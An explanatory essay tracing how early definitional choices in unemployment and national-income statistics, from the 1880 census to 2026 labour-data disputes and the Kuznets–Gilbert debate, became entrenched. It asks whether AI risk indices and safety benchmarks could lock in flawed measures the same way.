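# How early choices in official statistics become locked in, and what that means for AI risk indices

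## What these numbers measure and when a choice is locked in

Official statistics are figures that governments compile and publish about a country's people and economy. The three that get the most attention in economic news are the unemployment rate, gross domestic product (GDP) and the consumer price index, which tracks inflation. Each depends on rules about what to count. A fairly small number of economists and officials wrote the basic rules, mostly between the 1910s and the 1950s and often under pressure, and many of those rules are still in force. Since about 2023, research groups, companies and legislators have been producing grades, scores and legal thresholds that summarise how dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) system is. If early choices in economic statistics outlived the reasons for them, early choices in these AI measures might too.

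### The three statistics

The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one. The labour force consists of people with jobs plus the unemployed, so a retired person, or a parent at home who is not looking for work, does not enter the calculation at all. For August 2026 the figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the US government's monthly jobs release, work out like this:

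7,031,000 unemployed ÷ 169,777,000 in the labour force = 4.1%

GDP is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. "Final" keeps statisticians from counting the same thing twice. Take an invented economy in which a miller sells flour to a baker for $30 and the baker sells bread to households for $100. GDP is $100 and not $130, because the price of the bread already includes the flour. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product*, a glossary entry from the agency that compiles the US figure, also defines GDP as value added, meaning each producer's output less what that producer used up. The total is the same:

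$30 (miller) + ($100 − $30) (baker) = $100

Adding up what households, businesses, government and foreign buyers spend, less imports, is a third way to the same total.

A consumer price index follows the cost of a fixed "basket" of things that households buy, and sets the cost in some base period equal to 100. Suppose, in another invented case, that the basket cost $200 in the base period, $240 a year ago and $246 today. The index today is

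$246 ÷ $200 × 100 = 123

and a year ago it was 120, so inflation over the year is 2.5%. The US index, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* explains, is really a family of indexes for different places, goods and groups of people. The government uses it to raise Social Security payments and adjust tax brackets, and private parties use it to raise wages and rents.

### Construct, operational definition, headline figure

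Social scientists use the word *construct* for what a number is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes constructs as abstractions that nobody can observe directly. One of its examples is socioeconomic status, which researchers have to infer from things they can observe, such as income. Joblessness, the construct behind the unemployment rate, seems more concrete, but it is hard to define exactly who is jobless.

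An *operational definition* is the exact rule (a question, a formula, a cut-off) that turns the construct into a number. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* gives the rule for the US rate. Each month interviewers contact about 60,000 households and ask about one week. A person aged 16 or over counts as unemployed if they had no job that week, took at least one active step to find work in the previous four weeks, and could have started a job. Answering a job advertisement is an active step, but reading one is not. People on temporary layoff who expect their employer to recall them need not have looked for work. Any paid work in the week makes a person employed. A computer classifies people by applying the definitions to their answers; interviewers neither ask people whether they are unemployed nor decide it themselves.

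The bureau uses fictional cases to show how it classifies people. A teenager who has been thinking about looking for work but has made no specific effort to find it is outside the labour force. A student who by April has applied to three companies for summer work is also outside the labour force, because she could not start before the middle of June.

These details change the unemployment rate considerably. In August 2026, about 5.7 million people outside the labour force told interviewers that they wanted a job. Adding them to both the numerator and the denominator would raise the rate from 4.1% to about 7.3%. The bureau also publishes a broader measure, U-6, which adds only the 1.7 million of them who were available for work and had looked for it at some point in the past year, plus 4.4 million people who were working part time but wanted full-time work. On the August figures, U-6 comes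 to roughly 7.7%.

The bureau publishes a range of measures every month, all from the same interviews. The narrowest covers only people out of work for 15 weeks or more. The official rate is also one of these measures, and the notes to the St. Louis Fed's *Total Unemployed, Plus All Persons Marginally Attached to the Labor Force* data series label it U-3. A *headline figure* is the one number in such a group that the press, politicians and laws use, and U-3 is the headline because people quote it.

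The headline unemployment rate can mislead on its own because it can fall without anyone finding work. If 5 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and one of them stops looking, the rate falls from 5% to about 4% (4 in 99). In November 2026 the US rate fell to 4.0%, and *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the labour force had shrunk by about 178,000 in the same month. The economist Elise Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, said the rate had dropped for the "wrong" reasons. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted by Rainey, called the same jobs report "awesomely strong", on the view that most people who want work already have it. They disagree partly about how far the operational definition of unemployment had diverged from the construct that month, which the headline rate cannot settle.

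### A number can be reliable without being valid

*Construct validity* is how well a number measures the concept people use it to represent. The term comes from psychology. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the idea after a committee of the American Psychological Association had spent four years working on what researchers should check before they publish a test. The paper deals with tests of things that can't be observed, where researchers have no true value to compare the results with and so have to rely on indirect evidence.

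*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), following Jacobs and Wallach, lists several forms that such evidence can take. For the unemployment rate, one can check whether the rule covers every relevant part of the construct. An obvious possible omission is the 441,000 Americans who in August 2026 had stopped looking for work because they believed there was no job for them. One can also check whether the rate moves with other measures of the same construct, whether it picks up something else as well, as it did if people who still wanted work gave up looking in November, and whether it predicts what it should. The answers are matters of degree and depend on how the rate is used. The same 4.1% might be a decent guide to how hard employers find it to hire but a poor guide to how many families are short of work.

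*Reliability* is a different property, which a measure has if repeating it gives nearly the same result. The US unemployment figure is reliable in this sense. Every interviewer follows the same script, about three-quarters of the sample stays the same from one month to the next, and the bureau estimates a 90 percent chance that its figure is within about 300,000 of what a full census would find. But a second survey in the same week, run just as carefully, would also leave out the teenager who was thinking about looking for work, so repetition cannot reveal a gap in the rule itself. The same problem affects benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and researchers use to compare AI models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, points out that a benchmark can give the same score repeatedly while leaving out part of what it is meant to test. Reliability is still necessary,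 because a number that varies at random cannot track anything.

The two properties can also conflict. Daniel Mügge, a political scientist who led a research project on economic formulas, said in an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2021) that statisticians know about the gaps in their figures but often cannot fill them without adding noise. Putting a value on unpaid housework or a free phone map takes a lot of interpretation, so the wish for solid figures creates a bias against the newer and less clearly defined parts of the economy. In *The Urgent Need For Revolutionizing Economic Statistics*, the economist Diane Coyle writes that free digital services add nothing to GDP because their price is zero, even where they replace something that people used to pay for. An agency can therefore keep a series steady for good professional reasons while the series becomes a worse measure of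 the construct. Users may never notice, because, as Mügge says, the choices are invisible in the final figure.

### When a choice is locked in

*Lock-in*, for a statistic, means that a measure stays in use although people know what is wrong with it and have something better to hand. It requires three conditions:

1. The flaw is recognised. Experts or users have identified it and said so publicly.
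2. A workable alternative exists, which someone could produce with data and money that are realistically available.
3. The cost of switching, or the need for many parties to switch together, is what keeps the old rule in place.

The four-week search rule meets the first two conditions, but this doesn't establish the third. The first holds because the bureau acknowledges the argument that its official measure is too narrow, and the second because U-6 comes out every month from the same survey. The bureau says it uses such strict definitions to keep reporting uniform at any given time and over any period. That is a reason to favor the rule, but it doesn't prevent the bureau from changing it.

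A choice can also last a long time without being locked in. The bureau says that its basic concepts of employment and unemployment have changed little since the survey began in 1940. That might be lock-in, or the concepts might equally have been good ones that each later generation reviewed and agreed with. Or they may have a real but small flaw, and fixing it may matter less than keeping an unbroken series that lets economists compare 2026 with 1976.

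This last possibility complicates the definition, because a break in a series is itself a drawback of switching. One way to separate the two is to ask what would happen if the agency produced the old and new versions side by side for a while, so that users could join the two series. Such an overlap preserves most of the comparison with the past. If an agency could run one and the old rule still survives because a pension law or many contracts refer to it by name, continuity explains little, and the third condition looks much more likely.

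The choices of newcomers with no earlier commitments can also help show whether a formula is locked in. Mügge has proposed a research agenda on why governments pick one formula over its alternatives, and points out that the formulas have varied across countries and over time, so the present ones were hardly inevitable. If newcomers regularly choose a different formula while incumbents keep theirs, that is evidence of lock-in. Newcomers choosing the same formula is weaker evidence against lock-in, since they may copy a poor one just to be comparable with everyone else.

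Lock-in can happen even when every country acts sensibly. Ten countries might report a figure using an old formula, although each would prefer a new one if the other nine switched too. A country that switched alone could no longer compare its figure with the others, so all ten keep a formula that none of them would choose today.

### AI risk indices

An *AI risk index* is any published score, grade or level that summarises how dangerous an AI model is or how well its developer manages the danger. There are three kinds. In the first, an outside body reviews a developer's safety practices and gives the company a grade. The second is a score for a model, usually from benchmarks. HELM Safety, for example, tests language models on five benchmarks and reports a single mean. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) says people commonly read that mean as a measurement of how safe the model is. In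 the third, the law sets levels or thresholds, such as an amount of computing power used in training, and a developer takes on extra duties when its model crosses one.

The vocabulary of official statistics fits AI risk indices fairly well. In HELM Safety, the construct is safety, the operational definition is five sets of tests and a rule for averaging their scores, and the headline figure is the mean. Averaging, like the four-week rule, is a choice that affects the result. For example, a model that scored 0.9 on all five tests would have the same mean as one that scored 1.0 on four and 0.5 on the fifth. If the fifth test were the one about help with weapons, most people would not think the two models equally safe.

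Timing is a better reason to compare the two fields than their shared vocabulary. People already act on AI scores, and there is pressure to standardise them. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* notes that benchmark scores shape pre-release evaluations and procurement guidelines, and that few people audit what the scores measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that the scores often rest on chains of proxies, which are easily measured stand-ins for things that are hard to measure, and that designers assumed the links in these chains without justifying them. *Position: AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) calls for a "minimum viable" set of common metrics that regulators could compare across borders, though it would leave legal thresholds to each jurisdiction. Common metrics would be useful, but the quality of the first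 versions matters because people would come to depend on them, making them hard to change later.

The comparison may still fail, partly because AI changes faster. The ideas behind the unemployment rate have lasted more than eighty years, while developers replace AI models within months. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats benchmarks as instruments of governance and argues that economists and policy researchers pay little attention to how the assumptions behind them become outdated as models improve. It is unclear how this speed affects lock-in. Fast change might force the makers of an index to revise it too often for any choice to become locked in. Or it might make a number fixed in law badly wrong within three years, when an economic statistic would have taken thirty.

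Government agencies produce the three economic statistics, and laws and payments depend on them. Most AI risk indices come from private bodies, which can change a method or stop publishing at short notice without asking a legislature. This makes the indices easy to correct, but users have no assurance that the old and new versions will be published side by side for a time, or that there will be another edition.

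The United States has one official unemployment rate, whereas AI safety has many competing benchmarks that do not agree. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites work by Gringras (2026) that found almost no generalisability from one benchmark to another, so which model looks safer depends largely on which benchmark one picks. While this remains true, a user who dislikes one index can easily switch to another, and the third condition for lock-in is not met. Legal thresholds are the exception, because a developer cannot choose a different one and a legislature or regulator has to act to change them.

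## Unemployment: counting those who look for work, 1880 to today

The rule that people must look for work to count as unemployed comes from a small group of statisticians at a Depression relief agency in the late 1930s. US census takers had used a different test for more than fifty years before that. David Card, in *Origins of the Unemployment Rate* (2011), describes the switch as a victory for people who needed a usable number over those who wanted a theory first.

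### Gainful workers, 1880 to 1930

In the 1880 census, enumerators asked everyone aged 10 or over who reported an occupation how many weeks they had been unemployed in the past year. The labour force was, in effect, everyone with a "gainful occupation", meaning people who usually worked for wages or business income, or who helped to produce goods for sale. A carpenter with no work still counted as a gainful worker because carpentry was his usual work, but a woman of twenty looking for her first paid job did not, so enumerators did not ask her about unemployment.

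Card thinks this rule made sense while nearly all adult men worked or wanted to and most women worked at home. By the 1920s that description was out of date, but the rule stayed because there was no clear alternative. The rule was not locked in, because lock-in requires a workable alternative.

People argued about the count mainly when times were bad. *On the Controversies behind the Origins of the Federal Economic Statistics* (Rockoff, 2019) starts with Massachusetts in 1878, when some estimates put the state's unemployed at 250,000. Carroll Wright, the head of the state's labour statistics bureau, asked local officials to report only men who "really want work", and the total was at most 30,000. The census included questions on unemployment from 1880 to 1910 but not in 1920, just as a severe recession began. In 1921 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that employment had fallen by 5.5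 million, while a committee advising President Harding's conference on unemployment put the number of unemployed at no more than 3.5 million. A modern reconstruction that Rockoff cites gives 4.8 million.

The next dispute came in January 1930, a few months after the stock market crash. President Hoover announced that employment was rising, and Frances Perkins, the industrial commissioner of New York State, publicly disagreed, using her own figures from employers. That April's census should have settled the matter. Enumerators found that 5.0% of gainful workers had no job but could work and were looking. They separately counted a further 1.6% who had been laid off and were not yet searching.

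By the time the Census Bureau published these figures in June, many observers and politicians thought them far too low, and Congress ordered a second count in 21 cities for January 1931. In those cities, the share of people out of work and looking for a job rose from 8.2% at the census to 20.4% nine months later. So the original figure may have been roughly right for April but out of date when people read it. Mary van Kleeck, who chaired a statisticians' committee that had helped design the questions, objected to the census's scope because it had collected nothing on part-time workers who wanted more work.

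### The postal carriers' census of 1937

In August 1937 Congress authorised a national registration of the unemployed. Postal carriers would deliver a form, and anyone without work could choose to fill it in. Statisticians at the Census Bureau expected the returns to be hard to interpret, because nobody could know which unemployed people had not replied. To check the results, they got money for the Enumerative Check Census, in which postal carriers interviewed every family on a random sample of their routes.

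The interview sorted people by what they had done in one particular week:

1. Did the person work for pay or profit that week? If so, they were in the labour force, and the carrier asked whether they wanted more work.
2. If not, did they want work?
3. If they wanted it, were they able to work, and were they actively seeking it? Only those who answered yes to both were unemployed.

The carriers asked every non-worker who wanted work, even those with no usual occupation, whether they could work and were looking. The count therefore now included people seeking their first job.

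Wanting work, however, was no longer enough to be counted as unemployed. Many statisticians had come to distrust questions about willingness to work, because the answer depends on the job, hours and wage the respondent has in mind, and because few people in a depression would like to tell an interviewer that they did not want to work. John Webb, an economist at the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the largest federal relief agency, argued that "seeking work" is an activity that people can report just as they report working. His argument is about how reliable the answers are, and it doesn't show that looking for work is a better measure of joblessness than wanting a job.

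The survey put unemployment at 20.2%, plus or minus 0.9 points, among people aged 15 to 74. This figure includes workers on government relief projects, and without them it is 16.4%. Another 10.2% of the labour force had some work and wanted more. The statisticians could therefore have chosen a headline rate of 16%, 20% or 30% from the same interviews, and they chose 20%.

### How discouraged workers dropped out

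The WPA began a monthly version in December 1939, using a sample of households in 64 counties. According to Time magazine, no one had known for sure until then how many Americans were unemployed at any given moment. Time also reported that statisticians at both big union federations were impressed, having never been satisfied with their own estimates.

The new survey, the first monthly measure of US unemployment, was broader than the 1937 count in one respect. Interviewers asked people who were not looking for work why not, and counted them as unemployed if they were temporarily ill or believed there was no work to find. Economists now call the second group *discouraged workers*, and critics complain that today's unemployment measure leaves them out.

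During the war the government cared more about finding workers than finding jobs, and it used the survey to look for spare labour. By October 1944 the unemployment rate was below 1%. The Census Bureau, which had taken over the survey in 1942, was by then worried that interviewers were making assumptions about people such as housewives and students, and missing part-time jobs and job searches. A new questionnaire in July 1945 therefore asked first what the person's main activity had been last week, then whether they had done any paid work, then whether they had been looking for some. It omitted the earlier question about why people were not looking.

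Card treats this as the moment when discouraged workers left the count, and attributes the change to doubts about the reliability of their answers. But interviewers still had instructions to classify people as unemployed if they volunteered that they had stopped looking because there was no work. For the next two decades, two people in identical circumstances could end up in different categories because only one of them mentioned this.

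The economist Clarence Long, later a congressman, had already criticised the approach in 1942. He wrote that the WPA's measure was not unemployment, and that its origin was "more likely to be statistical expediency than economic theory". This was a fair description. Between 1920 and 1949, four leading journals of economics and statistics published 19 articles about measuring unemployment or the labour force, and 16 of them were in the statisticians' journal. Economists had mostly left the definition to officials, and the standard theory of the time divided people into those who worked and those who did not, with no separate category for those looking for work.

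The rule spread all the same. In 1947 the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which sets the standards that national statistical offices follow, replaced its own gainful-worker standard with one based on the WPA method. The theory came later. From the 1960s, starting with work by George Stigler, economists built models in which wages differ between employers, so that it pays a worker to spend time searching before accepting an offer. Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides won a Nobel prize for work in this field. Card calls the theory a belated justification for the measure, and it does explain why counting searchers is useful. But a theory about people who search has little to say on whether someone who has given up is jobless, which was the disputed point. (A theory that grows up around a measure can also help to keep it in place.)

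### Were relief workers unemployed?

Another early choice changed how historians see the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme against the Depression. In 1936 federal relief projects, most of them in construction, employed about 3.65 million people. The Census Bureau counted such workers as unemployed, as did the economist Stanley Lebergott, whose annual estimates for the 1930s became the standard ones. He reasoned that Americans wanted to measure the lack of *regular* work, and contrasted this with Nazi Germany, which had classed people in labour camps as employed.

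Darby (1975), in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, called counting relief workers as unemployed a major conceptual error. The relief jobs took 24 to 40 hours a week and paid competitive hourly wages, though over a year relief workers earned only about half as much as the average full-time employee. Darby argued that under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own definition, people who take a job and stop searching are employed, whatever the government's motive for hiring them. He traced the old practice partly to inertia and partly to a different question, which was how many normal jobs the economy would have to create to get back to normal.

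The two treatments produce very different recoveries. In Lebergott's series, unemployment falls 8 points, from 25.2% in 1933 to 17.0% in 1936. In Darby's, it falls 14 points, from 24.3% to 10.1%. Darby had a stake in the outcome because he was defending the monetarist view that an economy returns to full employment if no new shocks hit it, and the slow recovery of the 1930s was the main evidence against that view. An admirer of the New Deal could equally use his series to show that relief put millions of people to work.

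Evidence on how families behaved supports neither side fully. When a husband loses his job, his wife often starts looking for one. In *Added and Discouraged Workers in the Late 1930s*, Finegan and Margo (1993) found from 1940 census records that wives of relief workers were far less likely to be in the labour force than wives of unemployed men, which suggests that families did not experience relief work as unemployment. But relief workers' wives were also far less likely to be in the labour force than wives of men with ordinary jobs, so relief was evidently not an ordinary job. It seems best to keep both series, using Lebergott's to measure how far the regular economy had recovered and Darby's to measure how many people had neither a regular job nor relief work.

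Few users of the unemployment figures knew that relief workers could be counted as either employed or unemployed. Darby suspected that almost nobody at the bureau in 1975 realised that the figures it still printed for 1933 to 1943 included relief workers among the unemployed. By then the bureau counted people in similar programmes as employed, but its notes on historical comparability did not mention the difference.

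An invented town of 1,000 adults shows how much these choices matter. In this town, 560 adults have jobs, including 40 on relief projects and another 30 who work part time but want more hours. Sixty have no job and are looking for one, 20 want a job but have given up looking, and 360 do not want one.

| Who counts as unemployed | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| People searching | 60 ÷ (560 + 60) | 9.7% |
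| People searching and discouraged workers | 80 ÷ (560 + 80) | 12.5% |
| The same, plus part-timers who want more hours | 110 ÷ (560 + 80) | 17.2% |
| People searching and relief workers | 100 ÷ (560 + 60) | 16.1% |

Everyone's circumstances are the same in every row. Counting discouraged workers as unemployed raises both the numerator and the denominator, because the search rule had left them out of the labour force. Relief workers and part-timers are already in the denominator, so counting them as unemployed raises the rate more per person.

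### The rate in law and policy

After the war, laws and policies came to refer to the unemployment rate. The Humphrey-Hawkins Act of 1978 set a national goal of 4% unemployment among people aged 16 and over, to be reached within five years. In 1983, the deadline year, the rate fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and it did not reach 4% until December 1999. The Act had no penalty for missing the goal. But the 4% figure only made sense for the search-based measure, because the same goal would have been far more demanding under a definition that included discouraged workers and part-timers.

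Benefit rules have more force. Unemployed Americans who use up their ordinary benefits can sometimes get up to 13 more weeks, and federal law lets each state tie these extra weeks to its unemployment rate. In states that do, the payments start when the three-month average rate reaches 6.5% and is at least 10% higher than in the same period of either of the previous two years. This is a *trigger*, a value of a statistic at which a law or contract requires action. If a new definition raised the measured rate in such a state from 6.2% to 6.7%, the extra payments could start even if nobody had lost a job that month.

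The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tied its policy to the unemployment rate more loosely. In December 2012, with unemployment at 7.9%, it announced that it expected to keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5% and inflation remained under control. Unemployment then fell faster than many had expected, to 6.7% a year later. Some of the fall came from new jobs, but the share of adults in the labour force had also been dropping since the recession. In March 2014 the Fed dropped the 6.5% figure and said it would consider a wide range of information instead. It did not raise interest rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5.0%. Because the 6.5% figure was only guidance, the Fed could drop it as soon as it stopped being useful, whereas a state with a benefit trigger has to pay until someone amends the law.

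### Reviews, rival measures and a parallel survey

The first serious pressure to change the definition came from people who thought it too broad. In September 1961 *Reader's Digest* ran an article accusing the bureau of exaggerating unemployment to justify government spending. President Kennedy appointed a committee under the economist Robert Gordon, which investigated for nearly a year and found no manipulation. The committee endorsed classifying people by what they do. Its main concern was the remaining subjectivity, including the practice of counting people as unemployed if they volunteered that they had given up looking for work.

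The bureau and the Census Bureau began testing new questions on a separate sample in April 1964, and adopted many of them in January 1967. The old questionnaire had not specified how recently a person must have looked for work. Under the new rules, the person had to have looked within the past four weeks and be available to start, and interviewers asked what specific steps they had taken. The committee had wanted a fairly recent period but had no strong view on its length. The bureau chose four weeks because it reasoned that a search includes waiting for replies, so one week would be too short. New instructions also ended the ambiguity left over from 1945 by telling interviewers not to count discouraged workers as unemployed. The survey instead gained questions about why people outside the labour force were not looking for work.

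A second commission, under Sar Levitan, reconsidered the question in the late 1970s. Critics now made the opposite complaint, that the rate was too narrow and failed to capture hardship. The commission also left discouraged workers out. It judged that they were a weaker sign of available labour than some had claimed, and that the existing measure of discouragement did not test whether a person was free to take a job. It also did not accept that the unemployment rate should measure hardship, which depends on family income as much as on one person's work.

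In 1976 the bureau's commissioner, Julius Shiskin, responded to critics on both sides by introducing seven measures, U-1 to U-7, running from narrow to broad, with the official rate as U-5. The present set of six replaced them in 1995, and the official rate became U-3. The measures differ greatly in level but rise and fall together in recessions and recoveries. The choice of measure therefore makes little difference when judging whether the labour market is getting better or worse, but a great deal when estimating how many people are short of work. Even with the alternatives available, most reports still lead with U-3.

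This history counts against calling the search rule locked in. Two expert reviews considered the alternative and rejected it, for stated reasons that had little to do with how hard it would be to switch. They trusted what people reported doing more than what people reported believing. One can disagree with that judgement, since it favours reliability over validity and each review tightened the definition a little further. The case for lock-in is stronger for U-3's place as the *headline* rate, because benefit triggers and international comparisons all refer to it. How hard it would be to move them to another measure is unknown, since neither review proposed a change that would have required it.

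The bureau has also made large changes to the survey. In January 1994 it introduced a new questionnaire, which interviewers filled in on computers. The redesign narrowed the definition of discouraged workers to people who were available and had looked for work in the past year. It also reclassified from unemployed to outside the labour force a small group who were waiting to start a job and had not searched in the past four weeks. To find out how these changes would affect the figures, the bureau ran the new survey alongside the old one for about a year and a half, on a separate sample of households.

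This parallel survey indicated that the new methods would raise the unemployment rate by about half a percentage point, which proved too high. In the first months of 1994, the bureau gave the old questionnaire to the parallel sample and the new one to the main sample, so that statisticians could separate the effect of the questions from differences between the samples. They concluded that the redesign had hardly changed the overall rate. This suggests that a single *overlap period* with a small separate sample can mislead, and that swapping the methods between samples is a good way to catch the error.

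International standards have changed more than the US headline measure. In 2013 the International Conference of Labour Statisticians adopted a resolution that kept search and availability as the test of unemployment but added three broader measures of "labour underutilisation" alongside the ordinary rate. One includes people who want more hours, another includes people who want a job but are not searching or not available, and the third includes both groups. The resolution also narrowed employment to work for pay or profit, so a farmer who grows food mainly for her own family no longer counts as employed. In countries with many subsistence farmers, this can change the figures far more than any decision about discouraged workers.

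### Britain's claimant count

In the 1980s, Britain took its monthly headline unemployment figure from benefit records rather than a survey. The data were cheap and complete, but they had a weakness that the WPA's statisticians had avoided, because whenever the government changed the benefit rules, it also changed the unemployment figures.

In 1982 Britain's unemployment count switched from people registered as looking for work to people claiming benefits, which excluded jobless people who weren't entitled to any. In 1983 many men aged 60 and over left the count because they no longer had to sign on as unemployed to receive benefits. In 1988 most people under 18 lost the right to claim. The Unemployment Unit, a campaigning research group, counted around thirty changes over the period, nearly all of which lowered the total. Some had a defensible purpose, such as sparing older men an unnecessary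 weekly trip. Whatever the motives, the figures lost much of the public's trust because ministers who wanted lower unemployment also controlled the rules that defined it.

In 1998 the British government made the Labour Force Survey the source of its headline unemployment rate, replacing the discredited claimant count. The survey asks households about work and job search, using the international definition of unemployment. It was a better measure and had already run alongside the claimant count for years, so the government did not need to invent a replacement. The claimant count still appears as a secondary series.

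### Labour statistics in 2025 and 2026

That replacement now has problems too. By October 2023, so few households were answering the Labour Force Survey that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) stopped publishing the usual estimates for several months. It has since raised both the response rate and the number of households in the sample. In *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, written for the ONS in September, McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026) ask how the fall and recovery in response may have affected the estimates. If the people who stopped answering were more or less likely to have jobs than those who carried on, the employment figures would have drifted from the true level, and bringing those people back would make employment appear to change when it had not.

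To test this, the ONS linked survey records to the tax authority's payroll data, which cover employees whether or not they answer surveys. The work is at an early stage and the results are not official statistics. For now, the ONS advises people to draw on payroll data when they assess changes in employment. EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the survey showed 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while the payroll data showed 92,000 fewer. The ONS said that improvements to the survey had probably raised its employment growth figures for a time.

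A month later the official unemployment rate fell to 4.6%, while the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits rose and payrolls shrank by 32,000 over the same three months. In *We don't know how many people are unemployed*, the Labour MP Chris Curtis (2026) pointed out that ministers are blamed in some months and credited in others for changes that may not have occurred. Payroll data can't replace the official measure, because they record who has a job but not who else is looking for one. Applying the search rule therefore depends on people answering a survey.

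On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published a weak jobs report with large downward revisions to earlier months. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming that the numbers were "rigged" (Economic Policy Institute, *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*). He offered no evidence. The disputed figures came from the bureau's survey of employers, which counts jobs, not from the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. The bureau routinely revises these figures because some employers respond late.

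Two months later, a government shutdown stopped interviewers from collecting the household data for October 2025, so the monthly unemployment series has no figure for that month. The Senate voted 51 to 47 on 7 August 2026 to confirm a new commissioner, Brett Matsumoto, a career economist who joined the bureau in 2015. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, suggested that the appointment might ease worries about trust in the data.

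## National income becomes gross domestic product, 1934 to 1961

Economists mostly left the definition of unemployment to statisticians, but they argued openly about national income, the forerunner of GDP. Simon Kuznets, who produced the first official US figures, wanted them to reflect what people gain from the economy. Governments instead adopted a measure of total output, which counts weapons the same way as bread and leaves out unpaid housework.

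### What Kuznets wanted to measure

In 1932 Senator Robert La Follette got the Senate to ask the Commerce Department for estimates of national income since 1929. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), he believed that federal spending could help end the Depression and needed better data to decide where the money should go. The department brought in Kuznets from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private institute in New York, and put him in full charge. His report, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), reached the Senate in January 1934. National income had fallen by more than half from 1929 to 1932, and income from construction, mining and manufacturing by over 70%, according to Kane's *Measures and Motivations* (2012).

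Kuznets defined national income as the market value of everything produced, less the materials and equipment used up in producing it. He warned in the report that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from this total, a sentence that the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2018) quotes in making the case for data on who receives the income. PRIME's *Origins of National Income*, an essay from a network of economists, collects his examples of misuse. People would hear that income had fallen by 30% and conclude that welfare had fallen by 30%. Or they would hear that one country had twice the income of another and conclude that it was twice as well off, or could carry twice the debt. (European treaties later set debt limits as a share of GDP, which comes close to the last inference.)

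He went further three years later. Kuznets (1937), commenting on Copeland's *Concepts of National Income*, wrote that he would like to see estimates that left out whatever did people a disservice or was only a cost of earning a living. His list had four parts:

- all spending on arms
- most advertising
- much of what people spend on finance and speculation
- the costs of city life, such as subways and expensive housing

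He thought the costs of city life were perhaps the most important. On this view, a clerk's subway fare to work is a cost of production, like the flour in a loaf, but the total includes it, just as it would the fare for a pleasure trip, because the clerk pays it rather than the employer.

Kuznets applied the same reasoning to government. Suppose a town's bakery hires guards for $10 and sells its bread to households for $100. Total output is $100, since the price of the bread already covers the guards. The town then taxes the bakery $10 and hires the same guards as police. The bread still costs $100, but if statisticians treat whatever the government buys as a final product, measured output rises to $110, even though the town has no more bread or protection than before. Critics said this counted tax-financed spending twice.

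The 1937 list was a proposal for research that Kuznets admitted would be difficult. His own estimates kept to market prices because he thought figures for the public should follow the public's general idea of what is productive. Rockoff notes that in 1941 Kuznets still included battleships, bombers and poison gas, because Americans at the time considered them economic goods. The alternative that governments passed over in the 1940s was therefore only partly worked out. Leaving out arms, or treating them differently, needed only data that the Commerce Department already had, but nobody had shown how to separate useful advertising from the rest, or the expense of living in a city from the enjoyment of it.

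### The case for counting what the government buys

In Britain, John Maynard Keynes complained in his 1940 pamphlet *How to Pay for the War* that the government lacked decent figures for the resources it could draw on. The next year, the economists Richard Stone and James Meade produced a set of linked accounts for the Treasury. They used double-entry bookkeeping, which recorded every payment as one party's spending and another's income. *To GDP and beyond*, a history of the indicator, treats these accounts as the first system of national accounts.

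Milton Gilbert, who took over the Commerce Department's estimates in 1941, had a similar problem. According to the College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part Three*, planners wanted to know whether the country could make enough weapons fast enough, and how much civilians would have to give up. Many analysts tried to answer these questions using national income. For 1941, they subtracted $13 billion of defence spending from $94 billion of income, which left $81 billion for everything else. For 1943, they subtracted the White House's planned defence spending of $56 billion from a forecast income of $110 billion. That left $54 billion, so everything else would apparently have to shrink by a third.

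Gilbert showed that subtracting the defence budget from national income mixed two kinds of price. The defence budget was in the prices the government paid, which cover the seller's taxes and the wear on its machines. National income left out both. He proposed subtracting from gross national product (GNP) instead, which includes them. Using GNP also made economic sense, because the government could spend the tax revenue on the war and firms could put off replacing old machines. GNP, the usual headline figure in this period, is the output of a country's residents, including what they earn abroad, whereas GDP is the output of everyone inside its borders.

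Gilbert estimated that 42% of the war output planned for 1943 would come from more workers, longer hours and higher productivity, and another 48% from cutting private investment and durable goods such as cars. Only about 10% had to come from cuts to food, clothing, other everyday consumption and the government's civilian work. This forecast was much less frightening and meant the country could aim for more weapons.

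Including arms production in national income also helped governments plan how to control inflation. A worker in a tank factory spends her wages on the same scarce shoes and meat as a worker in a bakery. To judge how much tax or saving would stop prices from rising, a government has to count everyone's income, whether or not what they make benefits people.

Gilbert also argued more generally that a statistician who follows Kuznets must decide which purchases benefit people and which are regrettable necessities. Gilbert instead classified purchases only by who made them, and counted anything a household or the government bought as final. He accepted that other measures might suit other purposes, but thought his needed the least personal judgement.

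Kuznets replied that any total rests on a judgement about what the economy is for, and that treating all government purchases as final is such a judgement. This treatment also guarantees that public spending raises measured output, even if it does no one any good. He seems right. Gilbert's rule is easier to apply consistently, which makes the measure more reliable but not a better guide to welfare.

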